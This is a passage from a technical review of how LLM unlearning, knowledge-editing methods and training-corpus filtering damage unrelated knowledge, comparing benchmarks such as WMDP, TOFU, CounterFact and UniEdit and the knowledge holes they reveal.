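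The two tests also rank the methods differently. RMU scores 10 points higher than SimNPO on MMLU but 20 points lower on the boundary questions. However, SimNPO also removed much less hazardous knowledge. If we count only the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, RMU removed 84% of it on hazardous questions and 70% on boundary questions, while SimNPO removed 50% and 42%. Relative to the hazardous accuracy they removed, the two methods did almost the same damage on boundary questions, so SimNPO's higher boundary score is not evidence that it is more precise.

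The five methods rank in the same order on the boundary questions as on the hazardous ones. The order is also the same for Zephyr-7B in cybersecurity, and nearly the same for Llama-3-8B in both domains. It may be that none of these methods can separate hazardous knowledge from the harmless knowledge around it, or that the boundary questions, which GPT-5.2 modeled on the hazardous ones, draw on much of the same knowledge. The scores can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

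With only 100 questions per domain, a score of 47% has a standard error of about 5 points, much smaller than the 51-point fall. The near-perfect starting scores are a more serious weakness. Zephyr-7B correctly answered 66% of the hazardous biology questions but 98% of the boundary questions, which were supposed to require a doctorate, and Llama-3-8B answered all the boundary questions correctly. The questions may be easier than intended, or the wrong options may make the right answer easy to guess, as can happen when a language model writes both. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only three language models checked the biology questions, and one of them had written those questions. The results are good evidence that unlearning damaged answers to harmless questions in the field, but weaker evidence that it removed expert knowledge.

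Another result suggests that "lost" can mean different things. When Diamant and colleagues put other boundary questions and their answers before each biology question, ELM's accuracy rose from 28% to 93%, while RMU's fell from 47% to 25%. ELM evidently still had most of the knowledge, but someone who asked only the question would usually not have got it.

Nobody had tuned these models to do well at the boundary. For four of the methods, Diamant and colleagues used Zephyr-7B checkpoints that the methods' designers had released. Where they chose the settings themselves, they considered only hazardous accuracy and MMLU, as most researchers do.

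### Searching for knowledge holes

Someone has to guess where the damage will be before writing boundary questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, also used the unlearned model's own failures to find it. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
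3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The information in the forget set is not enough to answer it.

Ko and colleagues examined Li and colleagues' published RMU model and three gradient-based methods. They trained a model with each gradient-based method to unlearn 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, stopping when a language model classified none of the trained model's answers on those subjects as harmful.

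The first set of probes came from keywords in the forget data. For example, if a forgotten answer explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the keyword "mix" might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. A language model wrote 1,000 such questions from 200 biology texts and another 200 questions from the 50 harmful answers. GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any that might be answerable from the forget data. It also rated the models' answers to the remaining questions from 1 to 10.

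For the second set, Ko and colleagues trained another language model by reinforcement learning to write prompts that the unlearned model would fail on. For a prompt q and the unlearned model's response r, the main reward was

J(q, r) = 0 if q is invalid,
J(q, r) = 10 if q is valid and r is gibberish,
J(q, r) = c(q, r) otherwise,

where c runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. Extra rewards for variety discouraged the prompt writer from repeating one successful prompt. Ko and colleagues kept the prompts that earned a 10, applied the same filter and removed near-duplicates. This left 75 prompts for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods.

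The table shows average ratings before and after unlearning. The number in parentheses is the share of answers that got the lowest rating after unlearning. MMLU scores are percentages.

| Method | Keyword prompts | Searched prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 (45.7%) | 7.7 → 1.0 (98.7%) | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain loss | 7.3 → 2.3 (75.2%) | 6.1 → 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5 → 51.6 |
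| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 (38.5%) | 5.9 → 1.1 (89.4%) | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 7.3 → 3.7 (31.7%) | 6.2 → 1.2 (82.3%) | 53.5 → 53.6 |

The RMU model produced meaningless fragments when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. The gradient ascent model repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The NPO model could not explain how to catch a butterfly.

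For RMU, the prompts found by the search stayed close to the forgotten subject, on topics such as vaccines and virus detection. For the other three methods, they covered food, folklore and entertainment. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent does considerable damage on distant topics.

### Whether holes exist and how common they are

The 98.7% figure shows that some prompts make the unlearned model fail, but it gives almost no indication of how often a user would enter one. Ko and colleagues kept a searched prompt only if it had already made the unlearned model produce gibberish, so nearly all of these prompts were bound to score badly on a second test.

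Their own test of earlier checkpoints makes the difference clear. They measured an LLMU model at three points in training:

| Training step | Harmful answers | Keyword prompts | Searched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

At step 400, the average rating on keyword prompts was still close to the original 7.3, but the search found prompts with an average rating of 1.7. Any model of this size would probably do badly on some prompts that a thorough search could find, and running the same search on the original model would show how many.

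The keyword prompts are better evidence of how common the damage is, because Ko and colleagues did not choose them based on where the unlearned model failed. Ratings on these prompts also show that a strict stopping rule can add to the damage. Between steps 600 and 740, the share of harmful answers fell from 4%, equivalent to two answers in 50, to zero, while the average rating halved. A developer willing to accept that 4% could have stopped at step 600 and avoided most of the measured damage.

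The size of the damage also varies between training runs. In the main experiments, Ko and colleagues trained small added matrices and left the model's original parameters fixed. When they repeated LLMU with all parameters trainable, the average rating on keyword prompts fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1 across repetitions. Three language models used as judges gave similar ratings, so the choice of judge probably does not explain the result.

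A better estimate of prevalence would need a random sample of questions people actually ask. Neither the keywords nor the search provides one, because both start from data chosen for unlearning.

### How the forget corpus excuses a loss

Filtering reduced the 1,000 keyword prompts for RMU to 105, and the 200 written for the other methods to 161. Ko and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the forget data, because the biology texts are research papers that contain a lot of harmless material. If one of these papers explains what COVID-19 is, the model's failure to explain it counts as intended forgetting, and filtering removes the question from the test.

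The fourth condition is reasonable in that a test of collateral damage shouldn't penalize a model for forgetting what it was meant to forget. But here it also excuses losses that retraining without those papers wouldn't cause. A retrained model would still learn what COVID-19 is from newspapers and encyclopedias, so by that standard many of the discarded questions would have been legitimate tests.

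The filter may also have kept some questions it should have removed. Ko and colleagues describe the forget set as 200 texts sampled from the biology corpus, but Li and colleagues had trained the published model on the wider corpus. Papers outside the sample may answer some of the 105 remaining questions, and failures on those questions would not count as holes either. The 45.7% therefore depends heavily on which papers Li and colleagues chose and which ones the filter checked. If the forget set had contained only hazardous passages, many more failures would have counted as damage.

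### When the test is also the retain set

Ko and colleagues used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as the retain set for three gradient-based unlearning methods, following the convention for these methods. The original model scored 56.0% on TruthfulQA, and the unlearned models scored 57.5%, 58.1% and 60.7%. Because the benchmark was also the retain set, these gains are weak evidence that unlearning improved the model's general utility. The RMU model, whose retain set was Wikitext, scored 55.3% both before and after unlearning.

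LLMU had the largest gain on TruthfulQA, so anyone comparing the models on that benchmark alone would have chosen it. It also had the largest loss in conversation, where its MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10.

Thaker and colleagues found that a method can earn a high retain score without preserving any knowledge. They wrote a filter for TOFU that refuses to answer whenever the question or answer contains the name of an author on the forget list. It refused at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and got every retain question right. The filter worked because each TOFU question concerns a single author whose full name nearly always appears, but real requests may not include the full name.

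A less deliberate case involved an early version of ECO, a method that uses a classifier to decide which questions the model should fail on. The evaluation software put the subject name before each question, and many MMLU subject names include "college". The classifier had learned to recognize that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the subject names, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing which questions the model should fail on.

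Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions for what a model should forget and what it should keep. A method can do well on such a test just by telling the two kinds of question apart.

### Repairs that open new holes

The obvious remedy is to add the holes to the retain set. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU in two ways.

Ko and colleagues trained the unlearned model further on the prompts it had failed. With the ordinary training loss, ratings on the keyword prompts rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10%. With a KL loss, which pulls the answers back toward the original model's, harmful answers returned in 90% of cases, largely undoing the unlearning. When they ran the search again, they found new prompts with average ratings of 1.5 after the ordinary-loss repair and 2.3 after the KL repair.

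They then started again from the original model and unlearned it with a different retain set. The new set also had 817 prompts, of which 600 came from the search, 100 were keyword prompts and 117 were TruthfulQA questions. This time no harmful answers returned. Ratings on the keyword prompts rose from 3.4 to 6.1, but ratings on the searched prompts rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, even though the model had trained on those prompts.

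Two more rounds of repair brought no steady progress. The average rating on all the keyword prompts was 3.5 for the first unlearned model, then 6.1, 2.4 and 4.7 after the three rounds. Each new search found prompts with an average rating of about 1.1.

Ko and colleagues call this an "onion effect", in which each repair exposes another layer of damage. Their evidence does not clearly show this pattern. The search selects the worst prompts, so its score would be nearly the same whether a repair left ten failing prompts or ten thousand. The ratings on keyword prompts could show a trend, but they rose and fell by about as much as they varied between repetitions of LLMU in the other experiment. The first repair does show a direct conflict between restoring lost answers and keeping harmful ones out. Ko and colleagues suggest predicting which knowledge is at risk, as Su and colleagues' predictor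 is meant to do, and protecting it from the start.

### Holes in models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in models that take images as well as text. The researchers based their probes on the form of the forgotten answers. If a harmful answer gave step-by-step instructions, or used a phrase such as "fill A with B", they asked for an answer with the same pattern on a harmless topic.

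After unlearning unsafe image questions with RMU, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave no harmful answers, and its score on MMVet, a general test of questions about images, rose from 23.8 to 25.3. But the average quality of its answers on the probes fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. The model also lost some general ability, as its score on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, fell from 39.6 to 31.7.

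Another method, KL minimization, did a good deal of damage that successful removal can't explain. It reduced the share of harmful answers only from 65% to 60%, but answer quality on the probes fell to 2.85.

The proposed repair changes the forget loss so that it ignores the main directions in the model's activations, which are supposed to carry general patterns of language. On LLaVA, this kept answer quality at 7.07 with no harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model, it kept quality at 7.16, but the share of harmful answers rose from 17% before any unlearning to 80%. You, Chen and colleagues think that the smaller model did not separate general patterns from content well enough, and that the repair protected the wrong directions.

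### Harmless questions with the wrong word in them

When a prompt contains a word from the forget set, an unlearned model can also fail on a question it normally answers correctly. For example, Ling and colleagues' RMU model could not explain chlorophyll after a preface about biosecurity.

Thaker and colleagues tested this across MMLU by replacing one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer was still there, and the new option was usually absurd. They removed questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", because the virus might have become a correct answer to those. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After RMU, its accuracy on them fell by 28%, to near the level of guessing.

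Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, repeated the test with more methods. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% with RMU and two related methods, which all act on activations, and by 43.3% with six methods based on preference optimization, including NPO. They compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. Unlearning trains the model to produce disrupted activations whenever certain words appear, even in harmless questions.

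Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, agree with Dang and colleagues about RMU but not about NPO. They replaced a wrong answer option with a random word from a list of terms in the forget data. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a drop of 19%, as Dang and colleagues also found. But accuracy for NPO with a KL retain loss rose from 57.6% to 59.5%, whereas Dang and colleagues found a drop of 51% for that combination. Hu, Kale and colleagues suggest that NPO makes the inserted terms so improbable that the model rules them out. Both teams used Zephyr-7B and WMDP's forget data, but Dang and colleagues always inserted "SARS-CoV-2". The difference may come from that choice of words or from how strongly each team had trained its models.

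Dang and colleagues also propose a partial fix. In methods like RMU, the retain loss holds the activations z_θ for retained text close to the original activations z_0. They add a small random vector δ to the target at each step:

L_retain = average of ‖z_θ − (z_0 + δ)‖².

Adding the noise recovered 66% of the lost accuracy on average for the activation-based methods and 52% for the others, with little change in ordinary MMLU accuracy or in forgetting. For RMU itself, it recovered only 34%. It isn't obvious why the noise helps. Averaged over δ, the formula has the same gradient as the usual retain loss, so the benefit must come from the randomness of individual training steps.

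Few users will write a contract law question with a virus as one of the answer options, but people do mention sensitive subjects in ordinary requests. For example, someone might ask for help with a staff schedule for a COVID-19 clinic. MMLU has no questions like that.

### Questions that are partly about the forgotten subject

Real requests can also combine what a model should forget with what it should keep. Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. In their example, a model retrained without the forget set failed to name the first author but correctly named the second. Two models, one unlearned with preference optimization and the other with ECO, did well on retain questions alone but much worse on the pairs, mostly because they refused to answer either part. Gradient ascent scored lowest of the three on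 retain questions alone, but its score hardly changed when the questions were paired.

Hu, Kale and colleagues extended this to other benchmarks by measuring how much of the original model's answer to a harmless question reappeared in the unlearned model's reply. When a question about forgotten material came before the harmless one, this overlap fell by at least half for five methods on each of three forget sets. With gradient ascent on WMDP, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

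These figures probably exaggerate the damage. The baseline is the original model's answer to the harmless question alone, but the original model also words that answer differently when the prompt contains a second question. In one published example, its statements of Euler's theorem with and without the second question share little wording. Without a score for the original model on the combined prompts, we can't tell how much of the drop came from unlearning.

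Joining two unrelated questions is also artificial, as Hu, Kale and colleagues acknowledge. They give a more natural example in a single question, whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a biological weapon. A developer who puts this question in either the forget set or the retain set is deciding whether patients should get an answer. If the developer leaves it out of both, whether patients get an answer depends on the unlearning method.

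### Facts that the user supplies

Unlearning can also damage a model's ability to use information in its prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from Amazon and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this by giving unlearned models the removed fact in the prompt and then asking about it. The forget set covered 5% of TOFU's authors. The table shows the results for Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Utility" is TOFU's usual score for everything outside the forget set.

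| Method | Fact not supplied | Fact supplied | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| NPO with added term | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| UNDIAL with added term | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| RMU with added term | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

RMU had the highest utility of the three ordinary methods and the best forgetting, but it could not use the supplied facts at all. NPO's failures were less obvious and perhaps more likely to mislead. When given a passage stating that an invented writer had grown up in Karachi, the NPO model gave Tokyo as the answer.

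A model retrained without the removed facts could still read them in a prompt, so losing that ability is clearly collateral damage by the standard of retraining. The loss would matter to someone who has had their records removed from a model and later pastes in their résumé for help with it. TOFU's utility score can't detect this loss because none of its questions supplies a removed fact.

The added term in the last three rows is a KL loss on the forget questions with the relevant facts included in the prompt:

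λ_c · average of KL( π_θ(·|q, c) ‖ π_0(·|q, c) ),

where q is the question and c the text containing the fact. It is a retain loss on a kind of prompt that earlier retain sets had left out. For RMU, it restored almost all of the ability, at the cost of 0.03 in utility. For NPO, it also weakened forgetting slightly, from 0.19 to 0.25. Peng and colleagues found similar gains with Qwen3-8B, and smaller but still substantial ones when they buried the fact in a longer or contradictory text.

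The proposal covers only harmless but protected material, such as book chapters and personal records. A developer removing knowledge of biological weapons might not want the model to help someone who pastes in a dangerous protocol. Whether prompts containing the removed material belong in the retain set therefore depends on why the developer removed it.

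## What knowledge editing counts as unrelated

Model editing can target a single fact, and researchers have long tested whether edits damage anything else, but the result depends on which other facts they ask about.

### One changed fact and three tests

Researchers in knowledge editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit replaces only the object with a new one, o*, so (Louvre, city, Paris) might become (Louvre, city, Rome). Researchers often use false facts like this one because a model is unlikely to produce them before the edit.

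They usually test three things. An edit succeeds if the model answers "Rome" when asked for the Louvre's city. It has generality if the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. It has locality if answers to unrelated questions stay the same. If f is the original model, f′ the edited one and L a set of questions outside the scope of the edit, then

Locality = (1/|L|) · Σ 1[f′(q) = f(q)], summed over the questions q in L.

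The bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

This formula compares the edited model with the original model, so an edit that also corrects a wrong answer elsewhere lowers the score. An editing method that does nothing gets a perfect score. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) tried to make 10,000 edits to the open model GPT-J with a method called MEND. It barely changed either the score for unrelated facts, which they call specificity (from 83.5% to 83.0%), or the success score (from 15.2% to 15.7%).

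### Random facts and close neighbors

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced MEND and chose its unrelated questions at random. After an edit about the prime minister of the UK, for instance, they might ask which team Lionel Messi plays for. MEND trains a small network to turn a correction into a change of the model's weights, using the loss

c · L_edit + L_loc,

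where L_loc is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit on randomly sampled inputs. It is therefore a retain loss, and random inputs serve both to train the editor and to test it.

The zsRE benchmark, adapted from an older question-answering dataset, also uses random facts. Each record contains a fact to edit, a rewording of it and one unrelated fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the unrelated fact as a random item from the same dataset. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, describe it as a natural question, one that somebody really asked. In either case, the choice does not depend on the edit, so zsRE gives a rough estimate of average damage across many facts.

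Meng, Bau and colleagues suspected that damage would fall mainly on related subjects, and they built CounterFact to look for it there. It contains 21,919 false edits. For each edit, they searched the database Wikidata for other subjects s′ for which (s′, r, o) is true, and sampled ten questions about them. When the edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, these neighbors are other things in Paris, such as the Eiffel Tower. The model passes a question if

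P(o | s′, r) > P(o* | s′, r),

which here means that it still considers Paris more likely than Rome.

The same methods score very differently on the two benchmarks. The table shows specificity, in percent, for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. ROME is the paper's own method, and KE, like MEND, trains a separate network to make edits.

| Editing method | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
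| Unedited model | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 23.4 | 70.3 |
| KE | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

All five methods look harmless on zsRE, but three of them lose about half the original score or more on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE specificity is "not a sensitive measure of model damage".

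The choice of unrelated facts may not explain the whole difference. The zsRE score is the share of correct answers, and the unedited model gets only 24% right, so editing can lower the score by at most 24 points. CounterFact only compares two answers, and its edits are false, which makes them harder to make. But the neighbors probably matter a good deal, since a method that overlearns "Rome" is more likely to change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location than about a footballer's team.

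CounterFact misses some losses too. Its specificity score covers other things in Paris but no other facts about the Louvre, such as who designed its glass pyramid. The score also compares only the probabilities of the old and new objects. If an edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in London, the model would still pass as long as it assigned Paris a higher probability than Rome.

### Four meanings of "unrelated"

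In *UniEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine several of these meanings in one benchmark of 311,000 entries drawn from Wikidata and covering 25 domains. To write a locality question, they randomly choose one of four starting points: the edited fact's subject, its relation, its object or a random entity. They then pick another fact containing it and may extend that fact into a chain of linked facts, always leaving out the edited fact. A language model turns the result into a question.

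For the Louvre edit, the four starting points could lead to these questions:

| Shared with the edit | Question whose answer should stay the same | Loss it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | General damage |
| Subject | Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid? | Other facts about the Louvre |
| Relation | In which city is the Prado? | Locations of other things |
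| Object | Which river flows through Rome? | Other facts about Rome |

An editing method that ruined every other fact about the edited subject, but nothing else, would lose almost none of its locality score on zsRE or CounterFact. It would lose all of it on a test made up only of same-subject questions, and about a quarter on UniEdit if all four starting points were equally common. All of these scores would be correct, but they would differ because each test gives the ruined facts a different weight.

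This kind of damage is quite plausible. When Peleg and colleagues made a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, other facts about the shuttle had the largest proportional losses. Meng and colleagues guard against something similar in ROME by adding a KL term when they compute a new fact, which keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original. This may help preserve the fact that the Louvre is a museum, but it doesn't directly protect the fact of who designed its pyramid.

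UniEdit's categories also rely on how people organize facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to closeness in the model's internal representations, which can differ from what people consider related. If that is right, some of the worst damage could affect facts with no obvious connection to the edit, and only the random questions could detect it.

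### The Wikipedia sample inside ROME and MEMIT

Several editing methods also have their own retain data, in the form of statistics. ROME treats one layer of the model as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the input vector to the layer's weight matrix W, and the value Wk is the output. For the last token of "Louvre", the key represents the subject and the value encodes facts about it.

To insert a new fact, ROME computes a key k* for the subject and a value v* that makes the model predict the new object. It then changes W as little as possible on the keys already in use, subject to the condition that k* must give v*. The solution is

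W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

C stands for the existing knowledge. It should be KKᵀ, where the columns of K are all the keys the model has stored, but nobody has a list of those. Meng and colleagues therefore estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying both sides of the solution by any other key k shows how far the edit changes the layer's output for it:

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

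The fraction equals 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for everything else, but how close depends on C. Suppose keys have only two coordinates and the Wikipedia sample uses the first much more than the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If k* = (1, 1), then C⁻¹k* = (0.01, 1). A key (1, 0), which looks like ordinary Wikipedia text, receives about 1% of the change, while a key (0, 1), which is rare in the sample, receives about 99%. If the sample used mostly the second coordinate, the two shares would be reversed.

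The method thus moves the change away from whatever is common in the sample. In ROME, the sample consists of 100,000 key vectors from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, with one vector for every token, including commas and words like "the". If that figure is literal, the sample is not much text. GPT-2 XL processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so about a hundred long articles would supply all the vectors.

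MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to thousands of edits at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents the two as versions of one objective, which combines preserving old associations with memorizing new ones. ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT lets errors on new facts be traded against errors on old ones. If K₁ contains the new keys and R the errors to be corrected, the update is

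Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λ · E[kkᵀ] + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

E[kkᵀ] is the average of kkᵀ over the Wikipedia sample, and λ sets the weight of that average. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 samples and a λ of 15,000 for GPT-J, and 50,000 samples and a λ of 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX. They acknowledge that they cannot access the keys stored during training, and assume that a random sample of inputs can represent those keys.

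Raising λ improved specificity and fluency but made the edits less successful and less general. The combined score peaked at a λ of about 10,000. This comparison presumably used CounterFact, since fluency is a CounterFact measure. If so, CounterFact's neighbor questions helped determine how much weight the Wikipedia sample should get.

The preservation is only partial. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7% on CounterFact but only from 27.0% to 26.6% on zsRE. Preservation is harder when the edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that CounterFact's neighbor score declines continuously as ROME or MEMIT adds more facts.

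### What AlphaEdit guarantees

AlphaEdit replaces this trade-off with a projection like the one Ronchetti uses for unlearning. Fang and colleagues put the sampled keys in a matrix K₀ with 100,000 columns and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. They discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, which are the directions that the sampled keys use, and collect the rest in a matrix Û. Every update has the form ΔP, where P = ÛÛᵀ. If the remaining eigenvalues count as zero, the layer responds to every sampled key as it did before:

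(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

Fang and colleagues say the columns of K₀ come from 100,000 subject–relation–object triples from Wikipedia, and they credit this practice to the MEMIT paper. But that paper mentions only samples of Wikitext, and the ROME paper specifies using every token. The difference affects what the guarantee covers, because a sample of facts about named subjects would not protect the same directions as a sample of ordinary tokens.

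Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence. AlphaEdit's specificity rose from 31.9% to 32.6% on zsRE, which suggests no damage, but fell from 89.5% to 67.9% on CounterFact. This was still the best CounterFact result of the eight methods they compared. MEMIT fell to 51.6% and ROME to 49.4%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random. AlphaEdit's specificity probably fell because its guarantee covers the sampled keys, while the neighbors' keys lie partly in the directions left open for editing.

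Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same specificity scores, 32.9% on zsRE and 69.0% on CounterFact. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the model worse at general reading and common-sense tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. They point out that the projection comes from one fixed sample, so the proof doesn't establish what happens to other knowledge as edits accumulate.

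### Tests that separate methods and tests that do not

MMLU has also served as a locality test. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) studies edits that teach a model a whole passage of text instead of one triple. An earlier paper on such edits measured locality by asking Llama2-7B-Chat a few MMLU questions after each edit. No method changed accuracy by more than 1.2%. This is unsurprising, because each edit concerned a single passage and averages over MMLU can hide the loss of a whole subject.

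Xiong and colleagues built three sets of locality data. One contains Wikipedia passages on topics close to the edit but without the same facts, another random passages from outside the 100 most relevant, and the third unrelated triples. They measured how much of the original model's wording remained in the edited model's answers, on a scale where 100 means no change. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the seven methods scored between 47.9 (ROME) and 63.1 (AlphaEdit) on one of their two benchmarks.

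The new data clearly separated the methods, but this was not a controlled comparison with MMLU because the models and some of the methods differed. Long answers, unlike multiple-choice answers, can also change in wording without losing any facts. Running both tests on the same edited models would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions.

Even a sensitive locality test may have little influence on which method ranks first. Xiong and colleagues rank methods by the average of success, generality and locality. Their own fine-tuning method came first with 82.4, although its locality score of 50.0 was the second lowest of the seven methods. AlphaEdit had the best locality but came last, with an average of 38.6, because it learned the passages poorly.

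Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, used same-subject questions in their benchmark, HalluEditBench. If an edit corrects the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, they ask who its CEO is and check whether the answer stays the same. On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. The exceptions were FT-M, a version of fine-tuning, which reached about 80% on Mistral, and in-context editing, which reached about 60% on Llama3-8B.

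These figures overstate the loss of knowledge. In-context editing changed about 40% of Llama 3's answers, even though it only adds the new fact to the prompt and leaves the weights alone. The model had lost none of its stored knowledge, so the added text must have interfered with its answers. Some of the changed answers may also have been improvements, because the score doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right.

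The rankings also depended heavily on the model. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, was second best on Llama2-7B and second worst on Mistral. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, went from worst on Llama2-7B to third best on Mistral. Results varied by subject too. In-context editing kept nearly 80% of Llama 3's answers about places but only about 50% of its answers about art. A single locality score is therefore poor evidence of how a method will behave on another model or subject.

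### Should the city change with the employer?

Some facts should change along with an edit, even though nobody edited them directly. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league changes, and his country of residence may change too. *ChainEdit* (2025) also uses the term for unwanted side effects, so a ripple effect can be either a wanted or an unwanted change.

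Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. Four of its six criteria require an answer to change. For example, if Prince gains a new sibling, that person must gain Prince as a sibling. The other two require answers to stay the same, so Prince must keep his existing siblings and his mother. Because the consequences of an edit can spread without limit, the benchmark only tests facts within two steps of the edited fact. It also relies on logical rules written by hand for each relation.

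For some relations, no single rule is right for every person. Suppose Ana works for a bank in Lisbon, and an edit changes her employer to a bank based in Porto. If she were a professional footballer changing clubs, the model should almost certainly change the city where she works too. But Ana might work remotely, or the new bank might have a Lisbon office, and the edit doesn't include this information.

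The expected answer to a test question has to be set in advance. The question tests locality if that answer is Lisbon, and ripple effects if it is Porto. In an invented example, 100 people change to an employer in another city, and 70 of them move while 30 stay. The table shows the percentage scores of an editing method that always updates the city and one that never does.

| Answer the test expects | Always updates | Never updates |
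|---|---|---|
| Old city | 0 | 100 |
| New city | 100 | 0 |
| Each person's true city | 70 | 30 |

The same two methods can look perfect or useless, depending on what the test's designers decided in advance. A model that said it no longer knew where Ana worked would score zero in every row, although that may be the most sensible response.

UniEdit sorts test questions by a rule, so a question can be counted as unrelated to an edit without anyone considering that case. Questions that depend on the edited triple test generality, and the rest test locality. Suppose an edit changes Ana's employer to one based in Porto. "In which city is Ana's employer based?" uses the edited triple, so the model must answer Porto. But Wikidata stores where a person works separately from who employs them. "In which city does Ana work?" could therefore become a locality question with Lisbon as the expected answer,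 even though most readers would expect the two answers to match.

HalluEditBench also draws both kinds of question from the same subject. When an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist, the answer for the CEO's name must stay the same, but the answer for the chief scientist's country of birth must change. Relations like place of work are harder to classify, because they usually change with the edited fact but don't have to.

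Current methods are much better at changing a fact than at updating the facts that depend on it. Cohen and colleagues tested three popular methods on five models and found that the methods often failed to make these related changes. A simple baseline that stated the new fact in the prompt did best. Huang and colleagues found that models edited with most methods answered multi-step questions no better than the unedited model, and often worse. If a benchmark wrongly counts a dependent fact as unrelated, it will tend to score this failure as good locality.

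For real changes, designers could look up what happened to each person and use the true city. They can't do this for the false edits in CounterFact and much of RippleEdits, which describe things that never happened. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if Rome belonged to France instead of Italy, the language spoken there should change as well. One could equally argue that Romans would still speak Italian. For such facts, it would be better to report how often the answer changed separately from the locality score, and let readers decide whether it should have changed.

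## Removing knowledge by filtering the training corpus

Unlearning and editing change a model that already exists. A developer can also leave documents out of the training corpus, so that the model never learns what is in them. The retain data are then the documents that pass the filter.

A model trained on the filtered corpus is the retraining reference that unlearning methods are meant to approximate, with the removed documents as the forget set. By that standard, none of the knowledge missing from the model counts as collateral damage. But if the filter discards a harmless virology textbook along with a hazardous paper, the textbook is mistakenly included in the forget set, and the standard doesn't count the loss to a student who asks the model about virology.

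### From a keyword list to a trained model

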